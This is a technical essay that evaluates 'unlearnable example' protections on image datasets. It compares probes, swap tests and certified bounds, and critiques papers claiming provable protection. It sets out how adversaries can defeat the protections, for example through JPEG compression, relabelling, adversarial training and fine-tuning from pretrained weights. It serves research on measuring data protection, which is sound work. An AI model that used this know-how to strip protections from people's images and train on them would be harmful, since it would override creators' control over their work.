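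Anyone who claims that protection is too expensive to remove should therefore report what removal costs, which can be read from the cost curve for the fine-tuning budget, and what the adversary's alternatives cost. If a licence for the photographer's pictures costs $5,000, having to spend $54 on cleaning them will not deter a company that is willing to take them without permission.

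## Feature shift and removal of information

JPEG compression raised accuracy on pictures with self-ensemble protection from 9% to 87%. The pictures therefore still held what a classifier needs, even though a network trained on them directly did worse than chance. A low score after fine-tuning leaves three questions open:

- Is the information in the data, so that some learner could get the relation between content and label from the protected pictures?
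- Is it in the trained model's features, the numbers that the model computes from a picture just before its last layer?
- Does the final classifier use it?

Clean test accuracy measures only what the final classifier does. If the classifier relies on the wrong features but the original relation between content and label can still be recovered from the protected data, the protection has caused a feature shift. The claim that the protection removed information is much stronger, because it means that no learner within stated limits can recover that relation.

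Adding a pattern that predicts one set of labels doesn't erase what a picture shows. With changes of at most 8/255, a person can still tell a sparrow from a finch, and a network can still use the content for other tasks. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, trained a network on Taskonomy, a dataset whose pictures have labels for several tasks. The network learned to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate depth and segment the picture, and error-minimising noise barely reduced its performance. The researchers think conflicts between the tasks weakened the noise, so a network trained for segmentation alone might do worse.

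### Mutual information and usable information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For a picture $X$ and its label $Y$, it is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the picture and $H(Y\mid X)$ is what remains afterwards. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Ten equally common labels have an uncertainty of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits.

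Protecting a dataset with label-dependent noise can raise the mutual information between pictures and labels. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of sparrows and finches, and the photographs are so blurred that the best possible classifier is always 80% sure. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.72 bits out of a possible 1, so a picture carries 0.28 bits about its label. The owner then adds one faint pattern to all sparrows and another to all finches. Anyone who can detect the patterns knows the label for certain, so a protected picture carries a full bit.

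If $S$ is the pattern, the information splits into two parts:

$$I(X,S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y\mid S)$$

The pattern determines the label, so the first part is the full bit and the second is zero. Once a network has learned the pattern, the bird's shape and plumage can't improve its predictions on the training set. But $I(X;Y)$ is still 0.28 bits, and the adversary needs that information to label a photograph without a pattern.

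Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted photograph carries as much information about its label as the original does, because decryption recovers every pixel, yet nobody without the key can use it. Usable information accounts for this by allowing only predictors from a limited class $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear classifiers:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H(Y) - \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y\mid X)\big]$$

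The last term is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the class can reach. With no limit on the class, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

Limiting the predictors is not enough for protected data, because training also has to find a good one. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained networks of different depths on protected CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean pictures. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and MI-UE is the group's own protection.

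| Training data | Two-layer network | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.15% | 80.68% | 94.45% |
| Autoregressive noise | 56.75% | 73.33% | 17.41% |
| Error-maximising noise | 55.78% | 31.38% | 11.21% |
| TUE | 48.75% | 28.37% | 11.25% |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.50% | 26.30% | 24.17% |
| MI-UE | 17.82% | 10.80% | 9.95% |

Autoregressive noise does not lower the two-layer network's accuracy, and an adversary who trains LeNet-5 on the noised data reaches 73%. The ResNet-18 is far more capable, but it learns to rely on the noise during training. Anyone who concluded from the ResNet-18 alone that the noise had removed the information would underestimate the adversary's accuracy by more than 50 points.

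It therefore makes sense to define removal by what the adversary can do. With $P(b)$ as the best clean accuracy at fine-tuning budget $b$, and $A_0(b)$ as the best accuracy at the same budget without the protected pictures, the usable contribution of the protected data is

$$U(b) = P(b) - A_0(b)$$

Removal within budget $b$ means $U(b)$ is zero. A single successful recipe disproves removal. Failed recipes can make it more plausible, but establishing it requires a proof that covers every learner in a class, which is the kind of proof certificates attempt.

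### A classifier that is always wrong

Suppose a model can tell ten bird species apart perfectly but always answers with the next species on the list, wrapping around from the tenth to the first. Its accuracy is 0%, but its answer still determines the correct label, so the output carries all 3.32 bits of information about the species. An adversary can reach 100% accuracy by renaming the outputs, and ten clean pictures, one of each species, are enough to work out the new names.

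The same thing happens when a model shifts its answers less consistently. Suppose it gives the next species 80% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining nine. Its accuracy is 2.2%, but its output carries 1.97 bits of information about the correct species. A model that guesses at random has an accuracy of 10%, and its output carries no information. The random model is more accurate, but renaming the first model's outputs raises its accuracy to 80%.

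A tester can check for this with the confusion matrix, which counts how often the model gives each answer for each true class. If $N_{ij}$ is the number of test pictures of class $i$ that the model labels $j$, the best accuracy after renaming is

$$\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_{i,\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one renamings. As with training recipes, the tester should choose the renaming on one set of clean pictures and score it on another. Estimates of mutual information from the same matrix are too high on average, by roughly $(K-1)^2/(2n\ln 2)$ bits for $K$ classes. For ten classes this is 0.006 bits with 10,000 pictures, which hardly matters, but 0.29 bits with 200.

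Error-maximising noise comes close to this example in practice. Fowl and colleagues used it to reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures to 6.25%. They then kept the protected pictures but replaced each label with the class that the owner's surrogate predicted. If the surrogate classified a protected picture of a dog as a cat, the new label was "cat". A ResNet-18 trained on the relabelled set reached 78.98% accuracy on clean pictures.

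Some of that 78.98% accuracy could have come from the surrogate's labels alone, because they contain information about how a well-trained model classifies pictures. To test this, the surrogate labeled house numbers from SVHN with CIFAR-10 classes, and a network trained on those pictures and labels reached 30.19% on clean CIFAR-10. The labels therefore explain some of the accuracy, but most of it depends on the protected pictures.

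Another experiment showed that the noise can add information about real classes. In the class-targeted version, the noise pushes every class towards the one three places further along the list, so airplanes move towards cats. The group relabelled the pictures to match and left out every photograph of a cat, so the only training pictures labelled "cat" were altered airplanes. The trained network could still recognise clean photographs of cats. The surrogate had learned about cats from clean data, and the noise carried some of that information into the altered airplanes.

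Fowl and colleagues consider relabelling impractical for an adversary, who would need the surrogate and therefore the clean data used to train it. This objection is fair when the noise pushes each picture in its own direction, but if the noise shifts whole classes by a fixed rule, the adversary needs only that rule. A few clean pictures per class should reveal it, because the group found that networks trained on such data confuse the same classes as the surrogate does.

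### Probing the features with a new last layer

Renaming works only if the model's mistakes are consistent. A more general test discards the last layer and examines the features underneath. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from random weights on protected CIFAR-10 and saved the weights after every epoch. For each saved network, they froze the features and trained a new linear layer (a linear probe) on 5,000 clean pictures, a tenth of the original training set. The procedure is also known as deep feature reweighting, after its use in correcting networks that rely on shortcuts.

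The group also probed an untrained ResNet-18, which reached 35.97% accuracy. Random filters still respond to colours and edges, and the new layer learns from the 5,000 clean pictures which responses go with which class. Only accuracy above this baseline can count as evidence that the network learned something from the protected pictures.

The best probe reached 69.99% on class-targeted error-maximising noise (which the paper calls adversarial poisoning), 34 points above the baseline. It reached 34.09% on class-wise error-minimising noise, slightly below random features. Networks trained on class-wise random patterns gave 66.79%, even though these patterns also stop ordinary training from generalising.

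The best time to probe the network depended on the protection. With error-maximising noise and NTGA, the features improved throughout training while clean test accuracy stayed low. With autoregressive noise and the random patterns, the features were best in the first few epochs and then deteriorated, so probing only the final model would have missed most of what the network had learned.

The large gains are convincing, but the small ones are less so. Sample-wise error-minimising noise gave 39.56% and robust error-minimising noise 41.02%, about 4 and 5 points above the baseline. However, a figure caption in the same paper puts the baseline at 40%, which would remove nearly all of both gains. The reported scores also come from the best of many checkpoints, whereas an untrained network has only one. Choosing the checkpoint on separate clean images would make the comparison fairer.

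The paper argues that the network learned something useful from every protected dataset, because every probe had a lower test loss than the probe on random features. This is weak evidence. The random-feature probe was right 36% of the time, but its loss of 2.379 was worse than the 2.303 that a model gets by giving all ten classes equal probability, so it must have been confidently wrong on many pictures. Some of the other probes may have had lower losses because they were less overconfident.

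The clean pictures can inflate a probe's score too. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the new layer has only 5,130 weights, and 5,000 labelled pictures can contribute a lot to its accuracy. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained entirely on 5,000 clean pictures reached 82.30%, well above the best probe. An adversary with that many clean pictures would get a more accurate model by training on them directly. So although the probe shows what is in the features, it doesn't show that the protected pictures are useful to an adversary.

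Repeating the probe with 10, 50, 500 and 5,000 clean pictures would help show where the accuracy comes from. If one picture per class gives high accuracy, the features must separate the classes well. If accuracy rises only with thousands of pictures, and rises just as fast on random features, it comes mostly from training the probe.

### Probing a pretrained model

All these networks started from random weights. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment on a pretrained model, which is the case that matters most for fine-tuning.

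Random features would be a badly misleading baseline for a pretrained network, whose features can be good before it sees any protected pictures. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a linear layer on a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 reached 93.03% accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10. The right baseline is the same pretrained network before fine-tuning, probed with the same clean pictures.

The tester needs to probe the features three times: before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on the originals, and after fine-tuning on the protected pictures. If the probes score 82%, 92% and 80%, the originals improved the features by ten points and the protected pictures made them two points worse, so there is no sign that the model learned anything useful from the protected pictures. Comparing the 80% with a random baseline of 36% would wrongly suggest that it had learned a great deal. If the adversary freezes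 every layer except the last, the features don't change, so all three scores are the same and the test serves no purpose.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) studied machine unlearning in models that had been made to forget one class. The models' accuracy on that class was 0%, but linear probes recovered it with 70% to 83% accuracy. Probing a model retrained without the class gave 45.1%, so features learned from other classes account for a good part of the probes' success. A test of data protection can use the same kind of baseline, which for the photographer would be a model fine-tuned on everything except her pictures. The numbers don't carry over to protected data, because the models in the study had originally learned the class from clean pictures.

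A low probe score also does not prove that the information is gone. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) tested a pretrained network on kidney scans, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best linear probe reached 0.605, not much better than the 0.544 from random weights. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the score to 0.840. The network may have learned part of this improvement from the labelled scans, and fine-tuning from random weights would help show how much. Either way, an owner who relied on the 0.605 would have underestimated an adversary who can change every layer.

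### Swapping the perturbations

A swap test adds perturbations to clean test pictures to check whether the final classifier predicts the picture's class or the class associated with the perturbation. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) ran this test in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* with four class-wise protections on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 86% to 100% when the perturbation matched the picture's class, 0% to 6% when it belonged to the next class, and 10% to 15% when it came from a random class. A classifier that used only the perturbation would score 100%, 0% and 10% in these three cases.

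The networks clearly relied on the patterns. The paper also suggests that they learned the patterns instead of any useful features, but a swap test can't show that. One of the four protections was autoregressive noise, where a probe found features that gave 58.73% accuracy. Another was CUDA, which blurs all pictures of a class with the same filter. When Kim and Sandoval-Segura sharpened the CUDA pictures with random filters and removed fine detail before training, clean accuracy rose from 23.25% to 78.53%, so the useful information was still in the data even if the first classifier hadn't used it.

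Liu and colleagues ran a swap test on more protections, putting perturbations from training pictures on unrelated test pictures. The table lists their results next to the clean accuracies and the best probes from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The middle column shows how often the network gave the label that belonged to the noise (chance is 10%).

| Protection | Clean test accuracy | Answer follows the noise | Best linear probe |
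|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising noise | 19.11% | 17.21% | 69.99% |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.57% | 99.52% | 58.73% |
| NTGA | 30.22% | 88.49% | 57.12% |
| Synthetic linear patterns | 23.92% | 93.64% | 43.31% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 23.24% | 17.97% | 41.02% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.82% | 44.26% | 39.56% |
| Random features, no training | – | – | 35.97% |

The clean accuracies all lie between 17% and 31%, but the swap test and probe results vary widely and are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.03). Error-maximising noise and robust error-minimising noise give nearly the same result in the swap test, yet their probe results differ by 29 points. Whether a classifier follows the noise is therefore a poor predictor of what its features contain.

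A low result in the swap test is especially hard to interpret because the network may be using the picture, or the noise may work only on the picture it was made for. The second explanation fits error-maximising noise better, because Fowl and colleagues found that their network correctly labelled 99.99% of its protected training pictures but only 6.16% of the same pictures without the noise.

The probe results may help explain what happens in a mixed training set. Among these six protections, those with better probe scores also tended to add more to a training set that was 90% protected (the rank correlation between probe score and clean-equivalent value was 0.77). Six methods from two laboratories are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern is what one would expect if networks learn useful features from some protected pictures and a few clean ones correct how the last layer uses those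 features.

### Comparing features directly

Similarity measures avoid training a probe. Wang and colleagues, who developed Shallow Semantic Camouflage, gave a network a picture with and without its perturbation and compared the outputs $f_l$ of each layer $l$ by their cosine:

$$S_l = \frac{\langle f_l(x),\, f_l(x+\delta)\rangle}{\|f_l(x)\|_2\,\|f_l(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

The similarity fell steadily with depth in networks trained from scratch on protected data, but stayed above 0.98 in the first two stages of pretrained networks with frozen early layers. This fits the group's measurements of the perturbation transfer rate, its term for the relative change in each layer's output.

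These numbers suggest that the later layers of the pretrained network receive almost the same input from a protected picture as from the original, so the content is still available to them. But if two outputs have equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.98 means they differ by $\sqrt{2-2\times0.98}$, or 20%, of that length. Different pictures can also have similar features, particularly where all the values are positive. The tester should therefore also compute the cosine between pictures of the same class and between pictures of different classes. If a sparrow and a finch have a similarity of 0.97, noise that lowers a picture's similarity to its original to 0.98 could matter a lot.

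Low similarity between a layer's old and new outputs doesn't prove that information was lost, because training could bring the cosine close to zero merely by reordering the layer's features. A high transfer rate doesn't prove that the noise has displaced the content either, though a rate close to zero does show that the layer barely responds to the noise.

Yong and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that ignores rotations and reorderings. It compares the pattern of similarities among a set of pictures in one model with the pattern among the same pictures in another. To find out how much similarity to expect, they compared ten models retrained without the forgotten class, each with a different seed, with a further retrained model, and found a CKA of 0.800 on that class. A model produced by one unlearning method had 0% accuracy on the class, as the retrained models did,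 but its CKA with them was only 0.517.

A tester could use the same design for data protection, with ten models fine-tuned without the owner's pictures as the reference. If the model trained on her protected pictures falls outside the range of those ten, the pictures changed its features more than a change of seed does. This could mean that the model learned from the pictures or that they disrupted it. If the model falls inside the range, the test found no effect, but Yong and colleagues rightly do not treat such a result as proof that there is none.

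Plots of features are even weaker evidence, because classes that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be easy to separate in the full space of hundreds of dimensions. Clusters of clean test pictures suggest that the features reflect real content, but tight clusters of protected training pictures may just mean that the network has learned the noise.

Ye and colleagues compare the training loss instead of the features. For each layer, they find the small change to the weights that alters the loss most:

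$$\text{SAL} = \max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\big|L(\theta_l+v)-L(\theta_l)\big|$$

Most protections gave low values, which the group takes to mean that the weights can't learn much from the data. Error-maximising noise was the exception, so they class it as ordinary poisoning rather than true unlearnability, which agrees with its high probe score. But autoregressive noise and error-minimising noise have very different probe scores, and a flat training loss can just mean that the network has fitted the shortcut very well. The measure reflects how training went, so testers still need a probe to find out what the features contain.

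### Relearning from a few clean pictures

A model that has kept useful features should need few clean examples to perform well. Yong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten data and counting the epochs until accuracy on the forgotten class reached 90%. This relearning test can detect information that a linear probe misses, because fine-tuning can change every layer.

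For protected data, the meaning of the result again depends on the starting point. The tester could take five clean pictures of each bird species and fine-tune three models on them: the pretrained model, the same model after training on the protected pictures, and the same model after training on the unprotected originals. If they reach 60%, 70% and 85% accuracy, the second model learned something from the protected pictures, because it does better than the pretrained model. If the second model reaches only 50%, training on the protected pictures damaged its features, but the adversary can go back to the pretrained weights and still get 60%.

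These percentages are invented, and with so few training pictures, real results would depend heavily on which ones the tester picked. Repeating the test with perhaps 20 random sets of five, and using the same sets for all three models, would reduce this dependence. The tester should also tune the learning rate separately for each starting model, since a network that has learned a shortcut may need larger steps to unlearn it.

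An adversary can also mix clean and protected pictures from the beginning. When Fowl and colleagues trained on 5,000 clean pictures and 45,000 with error-maximising noise, accuracy was 85.34%, three points higher than with the clean pictures alone. Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. They still describe such data as useless for training. With 25,000 clean pictures, the protected ones added nothing, so their value depended on how much the model could already learn from the clean pictures.

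### Methods that minimise mutual information

Two recent protections aim to reduce mutual information directly. They measure different quantities, and neither is the information that the protected data hold about the original relation between content and label, so reducing either quantity does not necessarily remove that information.

Zhu and colleagues estimate the mutual information between a network's features for clean pictures and for protected ones. This is difficult in hundreds of dimensions, so they first project the features onto single directions. The result was 0.71 for clean data, 0.67 for random noise, between 0.56 and 0.64 for eight earlier protections, and 0.50 for MI-UE. Other estimators gave different values but a similar overall trend, so the numbers are useful mainly for ranking.

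The group reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between the drop in accuracy and the drop in mutual information. That figure includes random noise, which has almost no effect, and MI-UE, which was designed to lower the mutual information estimate. For the eight earlier protections alone, the correlation is 0.57, which could easily be due to chance with so few methods. Autoregressive noise has the lowest mutual information of the eight but only the fifth-largest drop in accuracy.

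MI-UE makes the features of all protected pictures in a class nearly identical. The paper proves, under an assumption about the shape of the feature distribution, that a smaller spread within classes lowers an upper bound on the mutual information. In effect, the features contain little information about a protected picture beyond its class. But these are the features of one trained network, and another network can produce different ones from the same pictures. JPEG compression at quality 20 raised accuracy on MI-UE from 9.95% to 85.26%, while clean pictures with the same compression gave 86.57%. MI-UE had therefore left nearly all the useful information in the data, even though it had the lowest estimated mutual information of the methods.

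Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, aim to minimise the mutual information between a model's input $\hat X$ and its output $\hat Y$. Their argument starts from

$$I(\hat X;\hat Y) = H(\hat Y) - H(\hat Y\mid\hat X)$$

A trained network always gives the same output for the same picture, so they set the last term to zero and minimise $H(\hat Y)$. The formula they then optimise is the average, over pictures, of the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities:

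$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\sum_j f_j(x)\log f_j(x)\Big]$$

This measures how uncertain the model's answer is for each picture, which is $H(\hat Y\mid\hat X)$, the term that had just been set to zero. It is not $H(\hat Y)$, which measures how varied the answers are across the whole dataset.

The mix-up can reverse the meaning of the result. If a model labels ten equally common classes correctly and with complete certainty, the entropy for each picture is zero, so the formula is at its minimum, but the mutual information between input and output is at its maximum of 3.32 bits. If the model instead gives every class a probability of 10% for every picture, the formula is at its maximum and the mutual information is zero. Minimising the formula makes the model confident, much as error-minimising noise does, which probably explains why the protection works.

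The group reports that mutual information fell by 82% to 97% in five networks compared with normal models on clean data. If they used the same formula here, the fall shows only that the networks became more confident. A real fall of that size is implausible because the algorithm runs until the surrogate reaches a chosen accuracy on the protected pictures. If that accuracy were 99% on 100 equally common classes, the surrogate's output would have to carry at least 6.5 of the 6.64 bits in the label.

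They also argue that adding noise must make the label harder to determine from the picture. That is true of noise independent of the label, but here each class has its own pattern, as in the example of the sparrows and finches.

The protection is strong against ordinary training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it cut average accuracy over five networks from 72.78% to 3.77%. But the method is reversible by design, so that licensed users can train on the pictures. They receive the 100 class patterns, subtract the right one from each picture, and reach 71.92%. The small remaining loss comes from a watermark. Those patterns account for the whole recovery, and an adversary may not need to steal them, because all pictures in a class share the same pattern. Orthogonal projection removed this kind of noise almost completely on CIFAR-10.

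## Certified limits on what can be learned

A failed adversary does not rule out a better one. If a recipe reaches 15% clean test accuracy, then $P(b)$, the best accuracy achievable with budget $b$, is at least 15%, but it could still be 90%. In 2021, Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of augmentation against error-minimising noise and got no higher than 58.51%. Fu and colleagues then found that adversarial training works as well on data with this noise as on clean data.

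Experiments can only raise the lower limit on $P(b)$. A proof could give an upper limit, a certified accuracy that no learner within stated bounds can exceed. Two recent papers with "provably" in their titles prove different things.

### A bound for models near a surrogate

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue et al., 2025) defines the true learnability of a protected dataset as the highest clean accuracy among all the weights a learning algorithm might select after seeing the dataset. Nobody can compute this for a deep network. It would also be of little use if the definition allowed every algorithm, because an algorithm could ignore the data and return a good classifier obtained elsewhere.

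They therefore look only at weights around one surrogate. The owner trains a ResNet-18 on the protected pictures, which gives weights $\hat\theta$. She then adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, measures the clean accuracy $A$ of the noisy copy, and repeats this 1,000 times. The accuracy that a fraction $q$ of the noisy copies do not exceed is

$$h_q(\hat\theta) = \inf\{t : \Pr[A(\hat\theta+\varepsilon)\le t]\ge q\}$$

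The theorem extends this to noise centred on other weights. For every shift $\upsilon$ of length at most $\eta$,

$$h_q(\hat\theta+\upsilon)\ \le\ h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta), \qquad \bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The right-hand side of the inequality is the certified $(q,\eta)$-learnability.

With $q=0.9$, $\eta=1.0$ and $\sigma=0.8$, $\bar q$ is 0.9943. Suppose that 0.57% of the noisy copies around the surrogate score above 14%. In the worst case, all the weights that score above 14% lie beyond a flat boundary, and the centre moves straight towards it. The boundary is 2.53 standard deviations from the old centre and 1.28 from the new one, so the share of copies scoring above 14% rises to 10%. The share cannot exceed 10% around any centre within $\eta$ of the surrogate.

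The group also makes its own perturbations by optimising class-wise error-minimising noise while adding noise to the surrogate's weights, so that the perturbations work for many similar networks. This takes about 40 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. At the setting above, the certified limits are 13.72% on CIFAR-10, 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

To compare methods, the group adjusts each of these figures by the difference in accuracy between two surrogates. A guarantee should use the unadjusted limits, which are 14.40%, 1.54% and 1.46%. These limits apply only to the particular test pictures. Covering new pictures from the same distribution would add about 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, by the inequality the paper uses.

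### Which weights the certificate covers

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to each weight moves the network a distance of about $0.8\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}$, or 2,650. The shift $\eta$ adds at most 1. Almost all the models behind the 14.40% figure therefore lie in a thin shell far from the surrogate.

The limit does not apply even to the surrogate. The group's surrogate for ordinary error-minimising noise scores 14.68%, above its certified limit without the shift, which is 10.58% at $\eta=0.1$ and 13.74% at $\eta=1.0$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns 90% of random draws. But an adversary's model is not a random draw either, because training selects weights for their performance.

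Strong noise can also produce a low limit by wrecking the network. For one surrogate, the limit at $\eta=0.1$ falls from 17.26% with $\sigma=0.1$ to 10.61% with $\sigma=1.0$, although the protected pictures are the same. The certification tables include only protected data, so they lack a useful control: a surrogate trained on unprotected pictures. If that surrogate's limit were also around 14%, the figure would reflect the noise in the weights and not the protection.

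Wang and colleagues argue that the certificate covers ordinary training runs. They trained ten ResNet-18s on their protected pictures from different random weights, and the differences between runs had a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. They argue that noise with $\sigma=0.25$ falls within 0.5 of the surrogate's weights often enough to include such models. The probability of falling within 0.5 is about 95% for a single weight, but about $10^{-222{,}000}$ for all 11 million at once. The 0.01 figure also describes how much the ten models differed from each other, not from the surrogate.

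The accuracies measured on CIFAR-10 show what an adversary can do outside the certified set. CutOut masks part of each picture, MixUp blends pairs of pictures, and Fast AutoAugment searches for good combinations of changes.

| Training method | Protected pictures | Unprotected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.62% | 94.90% |
| CutOut | 12.05% | 95.18% |
| MixUp | 24.66% | 95.21% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 35.33% | 95.14% |
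| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 85.03% | 84.97% |

Adversarial training removes the protection entirely. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe the bound as applying to classifiers "under some constraints" and list wider coverage as future work. The photographer, however, cannot keep the company within those constraints.

### Recovery attacks

An attack in the same paper shows how much accuracy can change when the weights move only a short distance. The adversary trains a ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10, then fine-tunes it on 10,000 clean training images. After each step, the adversary pulls the weights back if they have moved further than $\eta$ from where fine-tuning began.

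Within a distance of 2.0, the attack raised accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37% for a network trained on the group's own protected pictures, and from 11.89% to 78.55% for one trained on pictures with ordinary error-minimising noise. Most of the recovery happened within 1.0. Judging by the 0.01 difference per weight, two of the ten ordinary runs would be about 33 apart, so the attack needed only a small fraction of that distance.

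When the group instead attacked the surrogate used for the certificate, accuracy rose only from 10.68% to 12.98%. That surrogate was trained on the same kind of protected pictures, but with noise on its weights, which makes a network insensitive to small weight changes. The contrast with 72.37% suggests that the certificate describes this unusual surrogate more than it describes the data.

The attacks are weaker evidence about what the protected pictures contributed. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, training a ResNet-18 on only 10,000 clean pictures gave 84.30%, which is more than either recovered network reached. An adversary with that many clean pictures would do better to start afresh, unless it has some reason to stay close to the old weights. (Wang and colleagues have in mind a participant in shared training who wants to avoid detection by the server.)

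The paper also reports a "best possible" recovery of 99.55%, from fine-tuning on the clean test set and scoring on the same pictures. This shows that good weights for those pictures exist nearby, but an adversary could not find them without the test labels. A large network may be memorising the 10,000 test labels. Repeating the attack with shuffled test labels would show how much of the 99.55% is memorisation.

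For later fine-tuning, the practical lesson is that a certificate for one trained model expires when training continues.

### Fine-tuning from other pretrained weights

Gaussian noise can in principle produce any set of weights, so every ResNet-18 trivially lies inside the certified set. But the 90% probability applies to random draws of that noise, so it can't be used as the probability that a company's fine-tuned model will stay below the limit.

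The set is easier to picture as a ball of radius 1.0 around the surrogate, although the theorem doesn't bound every model in that ball. Fine-tuned models would usually fall outside it anyway. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up surprisingly close together, while models trained from random weights end up further apart. But fine-tuning can still move a model much further than 1.0. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured how far it moved two language models and reported squared distances of 368.7 and 94.5, which correspond to distances of 19.2 and 9.7. These models are much larger than a ResNet-18, so the numbers are only a rough guide. An adversary who starts from different pretrained weights is even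 less likely to finish near the surrogate.

A large distance between two networks' weights can also be misleading. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, can move a network's weights a long way without changing its output. A layer of 512 units has about $10^{1166}$ orderings. Because the certificate uses noise of the same size on every weight, it holds equally around each reordered copy of the surrogate. A tester should therefore match up the units of two networks before measuring the distance between them.

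The owner can't enlarge the radius much by drawing more samples. Under the paper's confidence rule, 1,000 draws support a radius of just over 1.0 when $\sigma=0.8$ and $q=0.9$. A radius of 2 would need about 59,000 draws, and a radius of 10 would need more than $10^{43}$. Increasing $\sigma$ extends the radius, but the added noise does more damage to the networks being tested. A different architecture needs a new certificate, because its weights don't correspond to the surrogate's.

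### The lowest possible error

The second method replaces the neighbourhood of a surrogate with a limit that applies to every classifier. The Bayes error of a distribution $D$ is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on it, with unlimited data and computation:

$$\beta_D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[1-\max_c\, p(c\mid x)\big]$$

An ideal classifier is always 80% sure when it labels the blurred sparrows and finches, so the Bayes error is 20%. Adding a pattern to each class lowers it to zero. Zhang and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) try to raise the Bayes error by making the classes overlap.

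Nobody knows $p(c\mid x)$ for photographs, so they estimate it from similar pictures. A ResNet-18 turns each picture into features $m(x)$, and the similarity between two pictures is

$$s(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\big(-\|m(x_i)-m(x_j)\|^2/2w^2\big)$$

where $w$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The estimated probability of a class is its share of a picture's total similarity to all the others. Suppose a bird's similarities add up to 10, of which 7 come from birds, 2 from airplanes and 1 from frogs. The estimate is 70% for "bird", and the picture contributes an error of 0.30. Averaging over all pictures gives $\hat\beta$.

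The program then changes the pixels in the direction that raises $\hat\beta$, clips each change to 8/255, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, $\hat\beta$ rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453. If these were true Bayes errors, the best possible accuracy would have fallen from 94.35% to 75.47%.

These limits cannot be exact. A network trained on the clean pictures reached 95.12% accuracy, and its error of 4.88% is below the supposed minimum of 5.65%. This may be partly because the estimate uses a single network's features, which can discard information present in the pixels. The lowest error from those features can therefore be higher than the lowest error from the picture.

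The paper proves that the estimate $\hat\beta$ converges to the true Bayes error as the number of pictures $n$ grows, but one term of the error bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n\,w^{d}}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With the usual 512 features of a ResNet-18 and $w=0.5$, the bound becomes informative only beyond about $10^{154}$ pictures. The proof also assumes a random sample, but the program altered these pictures to raise the estimate. A good check would be to recompute $\hat\beta$ with another network's features. If it fell back towards 0.06, the overlap would exist mainly in the first network's features.

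### What "provably" means here

The theorem behind the word "provably" states only that $\hat\beta$ will not fall during the optimisation if the steps are small enough, and its proof has a gap. The proof needs a gradient that changes smoothly, but the formula takes a maximum over classes, so its gradient can jump when the leading class changes. Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient is bounded, which is a weaker property. The gap matters little in practice, because anyone can compute $\hat\beta$ before and after and see that it rose.

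The larger problem is that the limit applies to protected pictures, while the adversary wants to label clean ones. A Bayes error of 24.5% on the protected distribution would limit accuracy on that distribution, but changing the training pictures doesn't alter the Bayes error of the clean distribution.

Error on wrongly labeled data can be much higher than error on clean data. Suppose sparrows and finches are perfectly distinguishable, and the owner flips 40% of the training labels at random. No classifier can predict those labels with less than 40% error. But a classifier that learns the more common label for each kind of bird will be right on every clean picture, and an ordinary learner can find that classifier with enough training pictures.

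The project page for *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* calls the method "algorithm-agnostic" and argues that a higher Bayes error makes the best possible classifier less effective. That is true only for classifiers tested on the altered distribution. The method does protect against ordinary training, reducing clean accuracy to 28.12%, but this is 47 points below the maximum accuracy implied by the estimated Bayes error. Most of the drop must have another cause, perhaps features that mislead the network on clean pictures. The drop in accuracy on mixed training sets is also an experimental result that the theorem doesn't imply.

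The problem is clearer when the adversary starts with a pretrained model. CLIP's reported accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 is 96.2%, well above 75.47%, before the company uses a single protected picture. Neither paper tests an adversary with pretrained weights. Such weights undid most earlier protections in the main comparison by Li and colleagues, but that comparison includes neither paper's method.

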